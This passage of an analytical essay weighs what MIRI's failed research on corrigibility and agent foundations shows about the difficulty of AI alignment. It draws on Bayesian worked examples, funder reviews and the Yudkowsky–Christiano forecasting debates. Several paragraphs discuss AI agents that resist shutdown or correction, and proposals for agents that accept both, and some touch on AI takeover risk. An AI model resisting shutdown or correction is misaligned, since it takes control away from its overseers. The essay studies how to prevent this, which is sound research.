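Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion in *AGI Ruin*. He cited MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility and argued that corrigibility runs against the kind of reasoning that makes a system generally capable. He compared training for it to getting a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. Developers might manage this on the training examples, but he expected it to break on new problems. He thought the alternative, an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection and so never needs correcting, was even further out of reach. Much of his pessimism therefore depends on corrigibility being this hard to achieve.

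*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives MIRI's reasons for generalizing from its failure. MIRI ran workshops on corrigibility with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody came up with a really good idea. If there were a natural design for a mind that lets people fix its mistakes, MIRI would have hoped to see a simple version of it in toy models, and real-world complications don't make the problem easier. The material also concedes that humanity has not come close to exhausting the problem and has put far less effort into it than into string theory.

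Christiano replied that the failed search for a formula is "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable. He wrote that society had spent very little effort on alignment, and he doubted that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. He also thinks Yudkowsky is too quick to become pessimistic about a whole line of research when one technique fails, since later researchers can choose better versions.

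The more likely MIRI was to find a formula if one existed, the more its failure suggests that none exists. Suppose there was a 50% chance that a simple formula existed. If MIRI and its guests had an 80% chance of finding it, their failure lowers the probability that it exists to 17%. If they had a 20% chance, the probability only falls to 44%. For a few workshops and a small research group, 20% is probably the closer estimate. A corrigible system also might not need a formula. People bred obedient dogs without a mathematical theory of obedience, although dogs are less intelligent than their owners.

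Several readers who commented on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected that MIRI had only tested agents that maximize expected utility. Animals, companies and language models often don't behave that way. Others defended the assumption as the best available theory of rational choice, and suggested that a very capable system would tend to modify itself to fit the theory, since others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. One critic said that strong evidence would take about twenty papers, counting the 2015 paper as one, each relaxing the assumptions in a different way and proving what remained impossible.

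Other researchers have since tried different assumptions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed agents that compare only histories of the same length, so that they have no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown and run longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this can hurt performance, and that such agents treat a very small chance of continuing to run despite a shutdown command as a certainty. It instead offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent can be exactly corrigible in a one-round off-switch game. The proof extends to agents that create other agents, with a limit on the chance of a violation, provided the agent has learned its safety values accurately and plans nearly optimally. Accurate learning is a large condition to meet, because Yudkowsky's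 complaint about current training is that nobody knows how to put a chosen value into a network.

Researchers don't even agree on the requirements. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down and limits the duty to obey to specified circumstances. It also drops the rule against causing a shutdown, since a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. All this makes it more likely that MIRI got stuck partly because of how it had framed the problem, but it doesn't show how to train a very capable system to be corrigible.

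Max Harms, who has written at length about AI whose only goal is corrigibility, takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's. He thinks developers might get a corrigible agent without a major theoretical breakthrough if nearly corrigible systems tend to become more corrigible over time. There are theoretical arguments for and against this, and he doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure of the outcome. But he wouldn't bet his career, let alone the world, on his hopes.

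Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesianism was among the work MIRI highlighted in 2020, disagrees with both sides of the main dispute. Like Christiano, she thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident and gives too little argument for his views. But she is pessimistic about prosaic alignment, because nobody properly understands how deep learning generalizes, and methods that work in the lab may fail unexpectedly. She compares this to designing a rocket, where overlooking something important is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to improve its fuel economy.

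Kosoy is also pessimistic about formalizing corrigibility and would rather have AI systems learn what people value. But she expects her own theory to solve problems that MIRI could not. She thinks much of MIRI's research wrongly modelled reasoning on formal proof, when real reasoning works by running experiments and building models to explain the results. If she is right, MIRI's failure owes more to its theory than to the difficulty of alignment. Kosoy has a rival theory to promote, which is a reason to discount her optimism somewhat. Still, she shares many of MIRI's doubts and does not conclude from its failure that theoretical research cannot succeed.

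### Many failures or one?

One reader who replied to MIRI's January 2024 update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. The reader worried that MIRI was too attached to its own concepts and was calling further effort doomed because those concepts had not worked.

MIRI's projects had a lot in common. In 2018, Soares described the 2017 program as a close continuation of agent foundations, and said that people who weren't excited by the older work probably wouldn't be excited by the new. So disappointment with both programs should not count as two independent failures.

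The difference can be enormous. Take the earlier example in which 10% of approaches are valid if the problem is hard and 30% if it is easy, with even odds at the start. Suppose 15 people each pursue one approach until it has completely failed:

| How the 15 approaches are related | Chance that the problem is hard |
|---|---|
| All depend on the same assumption and are valid or flawed together | 56% |
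| Three independent groups of five, each with its own shared assumption | 68% |
| All 15 are independent | 98% |

Even 56% is too high for the real case, because nobody has pursued all of these approaches to complete failure.

Soares would probably grant much of this. He thought that, at the past decade's pace, research by people such as Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant would take about a century to produce a sufficient understanding of minds. But he wondered whether fifty people doing such work, instead of three to six, might find an idea that leads to a full solution. He also said that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated plans of the better kind, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even while doubting each plan.

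### The ether and the neural network

The reader who counted 10 to 20 people compared alignment to physics in the late nineteenth century. Physicists assumed that light travelled through a medium, the ether, and spent decades looking for it. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but kept the traditional notions of space and time. Albert Einstein abandoned those notions in 1905, and physicists no longer had a reason to look for the ether. On this analogy, alignment may look hopeless only because the people working on it share a mistaken assumption.

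The case does show that repeated failures can count against an assumption even when the underlying problem is one good idea from a solution. But the physicists had an advantage over MIRI, because an experiment had contradicted one of their predictions. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley built an instrument sensitive enough to detect the Earth's expected motion through the ether, and they found no sign of it. The result didn't settle which assumption was wrong, and Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink slightly in the direction of their motion. But every new theory had to explain the result, and MIRI had no such measurement. Physicists also had a successful theory of electromagnetism to build on, and Lorentz's equations survived the loss of the ether. Alignment has no comparable theory yet, and the analogy can't show that an equally compact answer exists.

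Yudkowsky thinks a different approach might work. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that actually work, and says that people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to a simple improvement in neural networks. For decades, most networks used the sigmoid function, which is very bad at passing training signals through many layers. The function that later replaced it in many networks just turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Yudkowsky fears that alignment researchers won't have decades to find similarly simple improvements.

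Neural networks are also the best-known case of a research line that came back after most people had given it up. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of very simple networks. For example, a network with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Many people took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and interest fell sharply in the 1970s. Networks with more layers can do the task, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized a practical way to train them. The corrigibility case is clearly similar, because MIRI proved results about a few formulas and Yudkowsky drew a conclusion about the whole idea.

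But people tell this story because neural networks succeeded. Suppose researchers abandoned 200 lines of work and 10 of them later flourished. Someone who collected only the comebacks would find 10 encouraging stories, even though any one abandoned line had only a 5% chance of recovering. To learn the real odds, a historian would have to list abandoned lines before knowing how they turned out, then count how many recovered. Neural networks also owed much of their later success to faster computers and far larger datasets, which more theoretical work on perceptrons in 1969 could not have supplied.

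## How large and how good MIRI's research effort was

A failed search is evidence of how hard a problem is only if the search could have succeeded, which depends on how many people took part, for how long, and how good their work was. MIRI describes technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, but it did that research full-time only from 2013. Most of its researchers were still fairly recent hires in 2016, when the funder Open Philanthropy examined MIRI closely.

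### Fewer than a hundred researcher-years

MIRI's announcements to donors give a rough count of its researchers. MIRI (2019) expected to have 20 research staff by February 2020, nine more than at the end of 2017, when it had about 11. In September 2016, it was planning "another doubling" of the team (MIRI 2016). If it completed that doubling by the end of 2017, it had five or six researchers in 2016 and probably fewer before then.

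| Years | Research staff | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | 3 to 6 | 12 to 24 |
| 2017 | about 6, rising to 11 | 8 or 9 |
| 2018 and 2019 | 11, rising to 19 | about 30 |
| 2020 | about 20 | about 20 |

That makes 70 to 85 researcher-years by the end of 2020, with just under 60 of them from 2017 through 2020. The 2017 program was MIRI's largest focus in those four years and may have taken half to three-quarters of the team's time, or 30 to 45 researcher-years. Agent foundations took up most of the team's time before 2017 and occupied a handful of people afterwards, for a total of perhaps 25 to 50 researcher-years.

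These figures could easily be off by a third. The team of 20 included engineers and one person on a six-month trial, and some staff also ran recruitment workshops (eight in 2019). But the count probably leaves out research associates such as Kosoy, who worked with MIRI without being on its staff.

The earlier example of 100 researcher-years therefore slightly overstates MIRI's total effort and greatly overstates the 2017 program's. With 40 researcher-years, and the even spread from 10 to 1,000,000, even a flawless team would have had only a 12% chance of solving alignment. That team's failure would raise the probability of the hard hypothesis from 40% to 45%. The failure of a team with a 30% chance of finding a solution within its reach would raise it to about 41%. Dearnaley's lowest estimate of the whole field's effort is 3,600 person-years, and MIRI's total is only about 2% of that.

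### What outside reviewers thought of the papers

The most thorough outside review of MIRI's research is Open Philanthropy's, from 2016, when it was deciding how much to give MIRI. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff, to learn what additional hires would contribute. Four results dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. The fifth dealt with how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

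Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic. Two of them read each of the four papers, and seven computer science professors and one graduate student provided outside reviews. MIRI had not yet written up the remaining result, on "logical induction", so it presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

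The advisors thought most of the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer said relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisors compared all the reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and added that a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time. The comparison is unflattering, but it doesn't measure MIRI's productivity, because it covers five results chosen partly to show what new people could do.

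The funder concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the funder might support. Most of the advisors did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the use of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

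Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed unless they had far more time to discuss the work, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was right, the lukewarm reviews are almost no evidence about the quality of its research. There is some support for this in the fact that Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisors, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. But the reviewers did recognize one paper as impressive, so unfamiliarity hadn't made them dismiss everything.

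Part of the gap may come from how MIRI picked its problems. MIRI asked what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Work on a drastically simplified problem will look remote from real AI systems, so a reviewer judging relevance will tend to mark it down even if the simplification is a sensible first step.

Within about a year, Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI from $500,000 for one year to $3.75 million over three. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the increase was largely due to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisors' opinions still left it skeptical, but it now saw a much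 stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

One enthusiastic review of one result is real evidence that MIRI could do first-rate work. The size of the grants is weaker evidence. The funder made the 2016 grant partly to recognize MIRI's early writing on alignment and the time its staff had put into the review. It gave more in 2017 partly because it had made other grants in the area and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

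### Whether a finished theory would have helped

Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, wrote his own longer assessment in 2017. He looked at the core of agent foundations, the search for a complete and principled theory, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design".

After many conversations with MIRI, Dewey still had trouble finding a crisp statement of why the work was necessary, so he wrote his own best version. In that version, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and after a certain point people may be unable to intervene. If its designers have no satisfying account of how it should reason, they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. They should therefore begin by understanding what they are building. Dewey compared this work to basic science, which has often proved useful in ways nobody could have predicted.

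He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted that the finished theory would apply to real systems. He had found no case of anyone using such a complete description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix its faults. The nearest thing was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought that was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

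Dewey estimated that a mature theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if there was relatively little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for other research. He was more hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, and he thought MIRI's theory would add little if that worked. He understood MIRI to believe that other research was very unlikely to make up for a lack of progress on the problems MIRI was studying. MIRI staff and others disputed several of his arguments and probabilities before he published them, and he expected some of them to be wrong.

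Few AI researchers had taken up the work, and Dewey counted that against it too. He tested this argument against MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Few professional philosophers had adopted that work either, but the small number he knew who had examined it seriously had persuaded him that it was a significant advance. He blamed its low uptake on poor communication and MIRI's position outside academia. *The Journal of Philosophy* later accepted a decision theory paper that Soares had written with Ben Levinstein, which suggests that Dewey was right about the decision theory work. But Dewey knew of no similar group of AI experts who had examined agent design closely and been impressed. AI researchers had also taken up other topics MIRI proposed, including corrigibility, so they weren't just ignoring MIRI.

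Suppose MIRI had a 25% chance of completing its theory, which is generous for such a small team. Multiplying that by Dewey's 20% gives a 5% chance that the work would significantly help. Anyone who accepted those numbers would have been 95% sure before MIRI started that the work would not significantly help, and would have learned little when it didn't.

### Research that outsiders could not check

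Neither assessment covers the 2017 program. MIRI kept its research private by default, mainly because it feared some of its ideas could speed up the development of dangerous AI. This policy also covered most of the projects that ran alongside the program, and MIRI warned that its public work was not representative. The policy applied before anyone knew what the research would produce, so the secrecy is not evidence that MIRI had found something powerful.

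Donors and other outsiders had to rely on general descriptions. In MIRI's appeal for funds at the end of 2019, Soares wrote that he felt less confused each week than the week before. In his one abstract example, the researchers would notice that order theory, the mathematics of arranging things in sequences and hierarchies, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems, and their framework would become simpler. MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. Soares expected exciting results before long, but a year later he had lost hope in the program.

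Soares's report was presumably sincere, but it could not help an outsider tell whether the team was making real headway. A team making headway on a hard problem would probably feel its confusion lifting, but so might a team building an elegant framework on a mistaken assumption.

Soares's three possible causes of the failure were poor implementation, inherent difficulty and a flaw in the theory. Someone who suspected poor implementation could go through the code and experiments to see whether a stronger team would have got further. Someone who suspected the theory could look for the assumption that was wrong. The case for inherent difficulty would be stronger if several capable teams tried the same approach and got stuck in the same place. MIRI's policy kept outsiders from doing any of this. It may also have made failure more likely, because a critic who could have spotted a flaw in 2018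 never saw the work.

There is limited evidence about how well MIRI carried out its research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was concerned that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and, apart from one recent hire, very little hands-on experience of machine learning. A year later, MIRI set out to find an alternative to the central method of machine learning. It did hire experienced engineers, including Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer, and a developer who had worked at Google and OpenAI, but other recruits were at the start of their careers.

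During the pandemic in 2020, many of MIRI's researchers moved to quieter places and lived and worked in small groups. MIRI reported that this seemed to shorten their feedback cycles and led them to run more experiments on the questions that mattered most to their plans. It listed the turn away from the 2017 program as the biggest resulting change of direction. If better working habits exposed the program's problems within a few months, the researchers might have found them years earlier with the same habits. That would suggest implementation was at least part of the explanation, though MIRI did not say so.

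### How staff describe the work

MIRI gave its researchers a lot of freedom. Buck Shlegeris, who worked there at the time, described its management as fairly flat. MIRI said its more mathematical research followed each person's own model of the problem, and that it did not expect everyone to agree. Abram Demski, for example, decided around December 2018 that it was a mistake to treat learning and decision-making as separate problems, and changed his research accordingly. This independence probably gave MIRI a wider range of ideas, but it also divided a small team among them.

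A staff member outside the research team later said that Fallenstein had started the new private directions, and that Soares and Yudkowsky put their time into them from 2017 to 2020 while Scott Garrabrant and others continued with agent foundations. MIRI's researchers disagreed about how tractable agent foundations was and how useful progress on it would be. Soares and Yudkowsky decided that agent foundations was no longer the best use of their own time, but not everyone at MIRI shared that conclusion.

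The most recent assessment from inside MIRI comes from Duncan Sabien, an employee who answered potential donors' questions during the 2025 fundraiser. Speaking personally, Sabien said the agent foundations team was a "slam dunk" at the time, because it produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. Sabien also said a "research push of 2020/2021" was absolutely the right bet, even though it had resulted in essentially nothing.

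It isn't clear which project that was. Sabien described an ambitious effort by many people on a speculative idea that had a chance of being amazing, which sounds like the program MIRI began in 2017. But the dates don't fit, because its leaders had moved their main efforts elsewhere by the end of 2020. Sabien may have been thinking of the program's last phase, or of one of the projects MIRI tried next. Until someone at MIRI clarifies this, outsiders shouldn't treat the remark as evidence of a second failure.

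Sabien's praise for agent foundations is compatible with the 2016 review because the two use different standards. Research can shape how a field talks about agency without doing much to make AI safer, and the funder was asking about safety. Sabien was also looking back nine years later, when more of the work was available. Because Sabien was speaking for an organization that was asking for money, the less flattering remarks are probably more reliable. One was that MIRI's small, clear projects succeeded more often than its large or vague ones. The 2017 program was large, and MIRI's public descriptions of it were very abstract, so by that standard it was unlikely to succeed from the start.

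One potential donor asked for a list of past projects, with the cost of each and, for any too dangerous to describe, at least the hours spent. Sabien replied that MIRI publishes some lists and budgets but not complete ones. The main reason, more than secrecy, is that MIRI wants to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. Some donors may be happy with that, but nobody outside MIRI can work out how often its projects succeed, which would help them interpret a failure.

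### Could MIRI have solved an ordinary research problem?

Christiano makes the harshest judgment of MIRI's abilities in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, where he doubts that it could solve most of the problems other fields solve routinely. If he is right, we should have expected MIRI to fail at alignment even if alignment is no harder than an ordinary problem in chemistry or computer science. He concluded that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is. He thought it might well be very hard, and that humanity might fail even if it is easy.

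He gave no argument for this claim about MIRI, so its weight depends on how well he knew the work. He knew it well, having collaborated with MIRI and reviewed its papers for Open Philanthropy. He had also been the most favorable of the four advisors.

The best reply starts from Christiano's point, in the same essay, that researchers in most fields choose problems that look just within reach, whereas people chose alignment because it was important, without making sure it was solvable. Established fields therefore owe part of their success to avoiding hopeless problems. They also have textbooks, trained specialists and methods that took decades to develop. A small group of outsiders would probably fail at a routine problem in polymer chemistry for lack of training, but we would learn little from that about whether they could make a start on a subject where nobody has any training. Logical induction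 and the decision theory papers suggest that MIRI could do good original work of that kind.

This is a fair defense of MIRI's researchers, but it gives less support to the idea that their failure is informative. If nobody had checked that alignment was within reach, even a talented team should have expected to fail at first. MIRI made early success even less likely by seeking out problems that stay unsolved after drastic simplification. Someone who accepts the reply might raise the assumed chance of finding a solution, if one is within reach, from 30% to 60%. The failure of a 40-researcher-year program would then raise the probability of the hard hypothesis from 40% to 43%.

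## MIRI's earlier beliefs and its record of judgment

By putting policy ahead of research, MIRI's leaders signaled that they didn't expect anyone to solve alignment in time. They have thought about the problem for longer than almost anyone, which gives outsiders who can't judge the technical arguments a reason to trust them. But that reason is weak if the leaders would probably have said the same thing about an easier problem. Their earlier statements and forecasts are the best guide to how likely that was.

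### When a pessimist announces pessimism

Imagine two kinds of expert. A discerning expert calls alignment very hard 90% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. A habitual pessimist calls it very hard either way. An outsider hears an expert call alignment very hard but doesn't know which kind is speaking. If r is the probability that the expert is discerning, then:

likelihood ratio = (0.9r + 1 − r) ÷ (0.2r + 1 − r)

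With a prior of 40% for the hard hypothesis, the report has these effects:

| Chance that the expert is discerning | Likelihood ratio | Hard hypothesis after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 | 75% |
| 80% | 2.6 | 63% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 51% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 44% |
| 0% | 1 | 40% |

A report from MIRI that alignment was going well would have been much stronger evidence. A habitual pessimist never calls the problem manageable, so only a discerning expert could have made that report. With r at 50%, it would have cut the probability of the hard hypothesis from 40% to 8%.

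Many people who follow AI safety had also heard MIRI's opinion long before 2020 and had already adjusted their estimates. They can't count the same opinion again, so only changes in MIRI's views are new evidence for them. With r at 50%, counting the opinion twice would raise the probability of the hard hypothesis from 40% to 63%, when the correct figure is 51%.

### What changed after 2018

In 2018, a MIRI staff member wrote a list for friends of reasons not to be extremely pessimistic about AI, and published it in December 2021 as *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment*. In a new introduction, the staff member named some points they would by then have added or removed. One they would have removed was that Soares and Yudkowsky felt "pretty good" about MIRI's current research. Another reason on the original list was that MIRI's researchers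 thought alignment was doable. The list described them as people who would drop a line of research if its chance of success seemed too low. By the end of 2020, Soares and Yudkowsky had dropped the 2017 program for that reason.

In the comments, the staff member wrote that MIRI was as pessimistic as ever about aligning deep neural networks, which was everyone else's approach. MIRI had instead looked for a kind of AI that would be easier to align, thinking the search would probably fail but was worth attempting. Overall, the staff member was only "a bit more pessimistic" than in 2018, and still thought solving alignment was the best route to a good future.

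So MIRI's leaders lost a hope that was modest to begin with. If they had given the 2017 program a 20% chance of success, they expected it to fail with 80% probability, so its failure could multiply their probability for any hypothesis by at most 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Someone who shared that expectation and started with a 40% probability that the problem was very hard could end no higher than 50%, and would reach 50% only if the program was certain to fail on a very hard problem.

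The staff member's remark about the bet came a year after the failure, and people often believe afterward that they expected what happened. Soares sounded hopeful in 2018, but he could have thought the work was going well and still expected it to fall short of its enormous goal.

The 2018 list contains a good argument against drawing strong conclusions from the failure. The staff member warned that someone who thinks hard about a problem and finds no solution can come to feel that none exists, because people are bad at noticing which parts of a subject they don't yet understand. Even ten thousand failed attempts don't matter once somebody finds one that works. The staff member concluded that people should either be less certain about how hard alignment is or base their confidence on very solid knowledge of the problem. MIRI's leaders would probably reply that they have that knowledge, and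 point to the arguments in *AGI Ruin*. Outsiders can weigh those arguments, but MIRI's change of strategy doesn't make the arguments stronger.

### How far MIRI was from other researchers

A 2021 survey asked people working on long-term AI risk two questions about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. The median answers among the 44 respondents were roughly 20% and 30%.

Five survey respondents identified themselves as MIRI staff, and two of them gave answers of about 96% to 98%, according to the discussion under Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). One participant in that discussion guessed that Yudkowsky was one of the two, but the survey was anonymous. Most of MIRI's staff didn't answer it, so it can't show what MIRI as a whole believed. The same participant recalled someone at MIRI writing that most of its researchers did not put the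 risk above 90%. After the January 2024 update, a staff member wrote that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares.

Even so, the gap between the two highest MIRI answers and the typical one is very large. Odds of 3 to 7 correspond to 30%, and odds of about 32 to 1 correspond to 97%, so moving from 30% to 97% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 75. In the earlier examples, the failure and the pivot had ratios between 1.1 and 3. The comparison is loose because the survey asked about catastrophe, not the hard hypothesis. But it suggests that MIRI's most pessimistic staff had reached their view mostly through arguments that other researchers had also heard and found less convincing.

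### Overconfident in both directions?

MIRI was once less pessimistic about its prospects. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said the institute existed to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He summed up the reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In 2013, MIRI adopted a softer mission statement, under which it would build such a system only "as necessary". Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, hoped it wouldn't be necessary. Yudkowsky still said that year that he had little hope of influencing some unrelated AI project decades later, and that the mission was to "just go do it".

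Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has argued with MIRI about strategy since 2004, thinks it has been overconfident twice. In 2011, he wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. He thought MIRI disagreed mainly because it was overconfident about how quickly it could solve both AI and alignment. Soares and Yudkowsky have since come to support enhancing human intelligence first, but Wei Dai now thinks MIRI is probably overconfident about how difficult alignment is. He doubts that anyone can be so sure about a problem this far ahead of solving it, and what he had read of MIRI's arguments didn't persuade him otherwise.

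Wei Dai is himself pessimistic. He puts the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeds at another 50%, for a total of 75%. He counts losing most of the future's potential value as doom, as well as extinction. He considers these odds more than enough to justify something like a pause in AI development. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar complaint from a less pessimistic position. It accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the argument that it is more than 98% likely, and raises the concern that MIRI's overconfidence has made the whole issue less credible.

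Wei Dai also criticized how MIRI would have checked its work. He once asked Yudkowsky how anyone would catch his mistakes if he were the only philosopher on the team. Another researcher agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident about finding solutions, but saw no sign that he would have mistaken a bad solution for a good one. The December 2020 statement supports that defense, because in it MIRI's leaders publicly acknowledged that their favorite project wasn't working.

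If Wei Dai is right, outsiders can still learn something from the direction in which MIRI's leaders changed their minds. After working on the problem, the leaders thought it was harder than they had hoped. Outsiders should give much less weight to how extreme the new estimate is, because the old one was extreme too.

### The argument over deferring to Yudkowsky

Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, made the best-known case against giving Yudkowsky's risk estimates special weight. After reading old papers and mailing lists, he came to think that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. The clearest example was Yudkowsky's belief as a young man that nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel rejects the excuse that this was like a silly high-school essay, since few people that age found an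 organization to prevent the disaster they predict. The old forecast also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI today.

Garfinkel concluded that this record at least cancels out Yudkowsky's advantages as a pioneer who has thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone. He also gave reasons to be wary of pioneers in general. They may be attached to their own theory, and they may have been early simply because they became confident before the evidence justified it. They have shown less open-mindedness than people who dismissed the idea at first and later changed their minds.

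After a long discussion, Garfinkel admitted that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. He had used the first examples that came to mind and described them in the essay as cherry-picked. He would have dropped or qualified one example, about Yudkowsky's use of theorems on rational choice. He stood by his claim that the record suggests a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. But a hand-picked list can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong, because nobody has counted the forecasts he left out.

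Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought the conclusion was far too strong. He considered Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and thought that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He added that many people without such a record have never made a big claim. He pointed out that the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible, had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but would still give his views substantial weight after correcting for that.

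In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the key claims behind his research, while Ngo and every other safety researcher put them at 10%. If we assume Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be, his 90% becomes 45%. A weighted average with 30% of the weight on that figure and 70% on everyone else's is 20.5%, about double the others' estimate.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the exact probabilities matter a great deal for decisions. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the probability of doom from AI at 99.99%. For someone who believes that, preventing a pandemic that could end humanity is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would be if AI posed no risk, because AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. For someone who puts the risk below 50%, it loses less than half its value. A MIRI staff member guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was less extreme,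 and Shah then supposed it might be about 95%, which would still make a large difference.

Garfinkel's most useful point is that a person can be unusually good at finding important ideas without being unusually good at assigning probabilities to them. Ngo defends Yudkowsky mostly on his ideas, where the evidence for him is strong. But the pivot was a judgment about probabilities, in which MIRI's leaders decided that one set of plans had almost no chance of working and another had slightly more. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read his arguments, but it doesn't make that judgment much more reliable.

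### Betting on the pace of AI

*Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI* points out that people who predict doom can be embarrassed but never vindicated, since nobody would be left to give them credit. MIRI's most important forecast therefore can't help its reputation, and outsiders have to judge MIRI by smaller predictions. The best-documented ones come from Yudkowsky's long argument with Paul Christiano.

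In a November 2021 debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement about how AI would progress into predictions. Christiano expects steady progress wherever many people are working, and expects many people to work on anything worth a lot of money. He therefore doubts that a neglected idea will suddenly produce world-changing AI. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence depends on several pieces that do little until enough of them come together. He gives the example of human evolution, in which our ancestors were slower than cheetahs for most of their history, and only very late did humans use their intelligence to build faster machines.

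During the debate, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a new program that could learn Atari video games from about two hours of play. He thought that, if the reports were right, it straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. He at first thought it was ten to a hundred times as efficient as earlier programs. An outside estimate put the gain at about fourfold, and Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought fourfold and twofold gains. DeepMind, the leading laboratory in that area, then published similar results. Yudkowsky told Christiano "you win a Bayes point" and agreed that a fourfold gain over two years didn't challenge his view at all.

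Yudkowsky did better on the other test. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded their predictions on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high-school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. Because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability, a gold would earn him one "bit" of credit. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much, a split of 67% to 33%. If no AI won gold, the split would move only to 52% to 48% in Christiano's favor.

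In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model worked under the same time limits as the human contestants, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

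Christiano had explained in advance why the bet wouldn't settle much. He was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Automated theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so his views on crowded fields barely applied. He and Yudkowsky had looked for a disagreement closer to their main dispute but hadn't found one. He also thought it would be reasonable not to change their views much, whoever won, since neither of them had considered the question carefully.

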